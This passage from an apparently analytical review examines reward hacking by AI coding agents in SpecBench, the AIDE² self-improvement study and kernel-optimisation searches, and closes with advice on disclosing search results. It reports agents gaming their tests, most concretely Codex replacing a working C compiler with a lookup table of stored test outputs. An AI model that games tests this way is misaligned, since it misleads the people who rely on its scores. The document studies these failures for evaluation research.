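Two versions reduced the KernelBench rate by 17 and 19 points. It is hard to see why about 15 reviews per run should help when 10 or 20 do not, so the 15% result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. Reviewing each new best score makes more sense, because that is when an exploit is most likely to have appeared. But the same rule raised the ALE-Bench rate by more than 20 points, although that benchmark had only ten problems, so a few could account for much of the change.

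The self-critique warned the model but did not change any score or remove any program, so a flagged kernel could remain the best candidate and become the parent of the next kernel. The experiment doesn't show how well self-critique would work if it could bar flagged candidates from becoming parents, as Vesper's reviewer can.

### SpecBench: cheating or unfinished work?

The same team built SpecBench to measure the gap on larger programs. In each of its 30 tasks, an agent must build a complete program from a written specification. The reference solutions range from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, one visible test may check joining two tables and another may check grouping rows, while a held-out test checks a query that does both. The specification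 requires such combinations to work, and the reference solutions pass every test.

Zhao and colleagues tried three search strategies, and none removed the gap. AIDE searches a tree of programs and usually extends the best one. Linear keeps revising the latest version. Autoresearch also works in a single chain but keeps the best version so far. OpenAI's agent Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, while the open-source agent OpenCode had its largest with AIDE. Anthropic's Claude Code had a gap of 43 to 48 points with all three.

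The gap was larger on larger programs. According to the main text, the 90th percentile of the gap rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. The abstract gives 28 points and does not mention the percentile. The fit has an R² of 0.21, so size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Some tasks have few held-out tests, such as the SQL database, which has 11, so each test moves its score by about 9 points.

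More capable models had smaller gaps between their scores on the visible and held-out tests. Nearly all scored close to 100% on the visible tests, but those with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, passed more of the held-out ones.

Zhao and colleagues call the difference the reward hacking gap and write that a positive gap "reflects the agent gaming the proxy". In one example that fits this description, Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its submission looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, but AIDE selected the table because its visible score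 was higher.

This also meets Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, because replacing the genuine compiler with the table raised the proxy score from 53% to 97% but lowered the held-out score from 43% to zero.

By contrast, a typical SpecBench failure is an unfinished program whose visible score overstates how much of it works. On the SQL database task, agents often wrote separate code for each command, and the pieces could not pass information to one another. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones. If the starting code passed almost nothing, the agent still improved both scores, and no real value was lost. Zhao and colleagues say that this kind of failure is the most common and is not deliberate, and that deliberate exploits are rare.

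Outside SpecBench, they also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. In nearly all the failures, it did not reject an invalid program. Its developers had relied on a well-known set of tests that contains only valid programs, so nothing had prompted them to add checks for invalid ones. Calling this reward hacking seems to stretch the term.

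The pattern across models also fits unfinished work, since weaker models would leave more combinations broken. The pattern doesn't rule out exploits, because weaker models may be more likely to take shortcuts.

A further experiment added tests of combined features to the visible set. If agents had neglected combinations only because no visible test covered them, the gap should have shrunk. It fell from 35 points to 9 on the SQL database, but grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that some combinations are hard to implement.

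Changes in the gap between visible and held-out scores are difficult to interpret here, because adding harder visible tests can shrink the gap without improving the program. Suppose a program passes all 50 visible tests of single features and half of the held-out tests, a gap of 50 points. If the researchers add 50 visible tests of combined features and the program passes half of them, its visible score falls to 75% and the gap to 25 points, although the code has not changed. The held-out score is a better measure of whether the extra tests helped.

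Harder held-out tests cause the same problem in other comparisons. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a lower score on private tasks may reflect unfamiliarity, greater difficulty, or both. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a zero gap doesn't guarantee quality either.

The evidence supports using SpecBench to measure how far visible tests overstate a program's quality, but not the claim that every gap between visible and held-out scores is reward hacking. To count exploits, researchers could look for edits that raise the visible score and lower the held-out one, then read the code. The cause of a gap affects the repair, because a stricter evaluator can block a lookup table, but an unfinished database needs more work or a better model.

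### A lineage in which exploits declined

In September 2026, Weco AI reported an apparently contrary result. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that repeatedly rewrites an AI research agent. Later versions of the agent produced fewer suspected exploits than the first.

AIDE² has two loops that use different scores. In the inner loop, the research agent improves the code for a task, such as training a model, and sees a public score after each attempt. When its budget runs out, it submits one solution. The system scores that solution on private data, and the average private score over all tasks is the agent's grade. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps the rewrite only if it earns the highest grade so far.

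An agent that fits its solutions too closely to the public score should therefore get a worse private grade. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites beat the current best agent on the public score but not on the private grade. A loop that used only the public score would probably have accepted some of them.

The private data are hidden from the research agent, but the outer loop uses them for selection, so chance can inflate the best grade. Over eight days, AIDE² produced 99 rewrites and accepted seven, and the best grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. If the grades had a random error of 0.01, the best of 100 equally good agents would score about 0.025 above average, a third of that rise. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran the agents on four benchmarks that had not influenced the search, and the final agent beat the first on all of them.

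To look for exploits, they had the agents write kernels, a kind of task not used in the search. They then ran the kernels in programs that train three kinds of model, which gave 38 combinations of kernel task and training program. A combination counted as reward hacking if the kernel was more than 2% faster by itself but kept less than half of that speedup in training, or if it crashed in training. The reward hacking rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 39% for the version from step 47 and 32% for the final version. The rate for Weco AI's human-designed agent was also 39%.

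Both kernel studies test whether a speedup survives in training, but they vary different things:

| | *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* | Srikanth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Length of one search, from 10 to 100 steps | Version of the agent, with 20 steps each |
| Language model | Three frontier models | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Counts as hacking | Faster alone, but training no faster or fails | More than 2% faster alone, but less than half survives or the kernel crashes |
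| Result | Rises from 26.4% to 57.8% | Falls from 55% to 32% |

The results are compatible because a longer search can produce more false gains with any given agent, while a better agent produces fewer in a search of the same length. To test both effects together, researchers could run the first and final agents for 100 steps and apply the same rule to both.

The decline is uncertain. The percentages correspond to 21, 15 and 12 of the 38 combinations. If the combinations were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 24-point fall would run from about 2 to 45 points. But combinations that share a kernel task are not independent, and all the versions come from one lineage.

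The hacking rate could also fall because an agent finds fewer visible speedups. An agent that made no kernel faster would have a rate of zero. A fairer comparison would also report the share of visible speedups that were false and the average speedup in training.

It is also unclear how strict the rule is. If "half of the speedup" refers to the whole training program, a kernel that doubles its speed must make training 1.5 times as fast. This is possible only if the original kernel took up at least two thirds of the training time, so most kernels with real speedups would fail. If the researchers timed the kernel separately inside the training program, the rule is much more reasonable.

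Several rewrites could have reduced exploits. The final agent includes in every coding prompt a reminder that private data will decide the score and that robust solutions are better. It also works on several approaches, while the first agent always extended the highest-scoring program. One rewrite repaired a scoring script that crashed on every test case whenever one case failed. Srikanth and colleagues do not claim to know which change mattered. They also did not compare against an outer loop that selected agents by public score, so the separation of the two scores is a plausible but undemonstrated explanation.

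### What to disclose about a search

Readers cannot tell from a single best score how much of a gain is real and how much comes from exploits, fitting or luck. A report of a search should therefore include four kinds of information.

**Held-out results.** Researchers should freeze their choice of program before running the held-out test, and report the result with its uncertainty. For searches that reuse test items, *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes freezing a shortlist after the search, then repeatedly splitting the items, using some to pick the winner and the others to measure it. Researchers should also report how often anyone looked at the held-out results and then changed the search, because each look leaks information about the test. In the worst case that Gallego analyses, the possible inflation after k yes-or-no answers from N test cases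 grows roughly as √(k/N), so a hundred answers allow about ten times as much inflation as one.

A reported gain should come with the number of candidates tried, including those from abandoned runs, because the best of 1,000 candidates is more likely to have scored well by luck than the best of ten. Readers also need to know how much computation the search used, preferably in tokens. Oved and colleagues found that one candidate from a program search used about six times as many tokens as a program that the model wrote independently. With equal token use, program search beat independent writing by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons, and by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on one geometry problem. The improvement over the starting program may be real in all these cases, but only the part that a simpler method would not have found is attributable to the search.

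The report should describe each exploit found and discarded, say when the team found it, and state whether they repaired the evaluator and rescored the archive. Giving the score before and after the correction also helps, as Lange and colleagues did with their averages of 3.13 and 1.49. Oved and colleagues recommend recording how much of the task each candidate completes during the search, so that nobody has to rerun old programs to find those that skipped most of it.

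The final comparison should use new measurements of both the winner and the baseline, taken on the same machine, and state the number of repetitions. If the original baseline timing was unusually slow, remeasuring only the winner can still inflate the measured speedup.

An invented example shows how these figures fit together. A team runs five searches for a faster kernel and evaluates 1,000 candidates in total:

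| Measurement | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Highest score during the searches, from an exploit | 9.40 |
| Highest score after repairing the evaluator and rescoring | 1.40 |
| The same kernel, timed again | 1.28 |
| The same kernel at held-out input sizes | 1.15 (95% interval 1.10 to 1.20) |
| The whole program with the new kernel | 1.02 |

The team should report a speedup of 1.15 for the kernel and 1.02 for the program. The fall from 1.40 to 1.28 is probably due to chance, and the further fall to 1.15 suggests that the search had fitted the kernel to the visible sizes. The fall from 1.15 to 1.02 is expected because the kernel took up about 15% of the program's running time, so making it 1.15 times as fast could speed up the program by at most about 2%.
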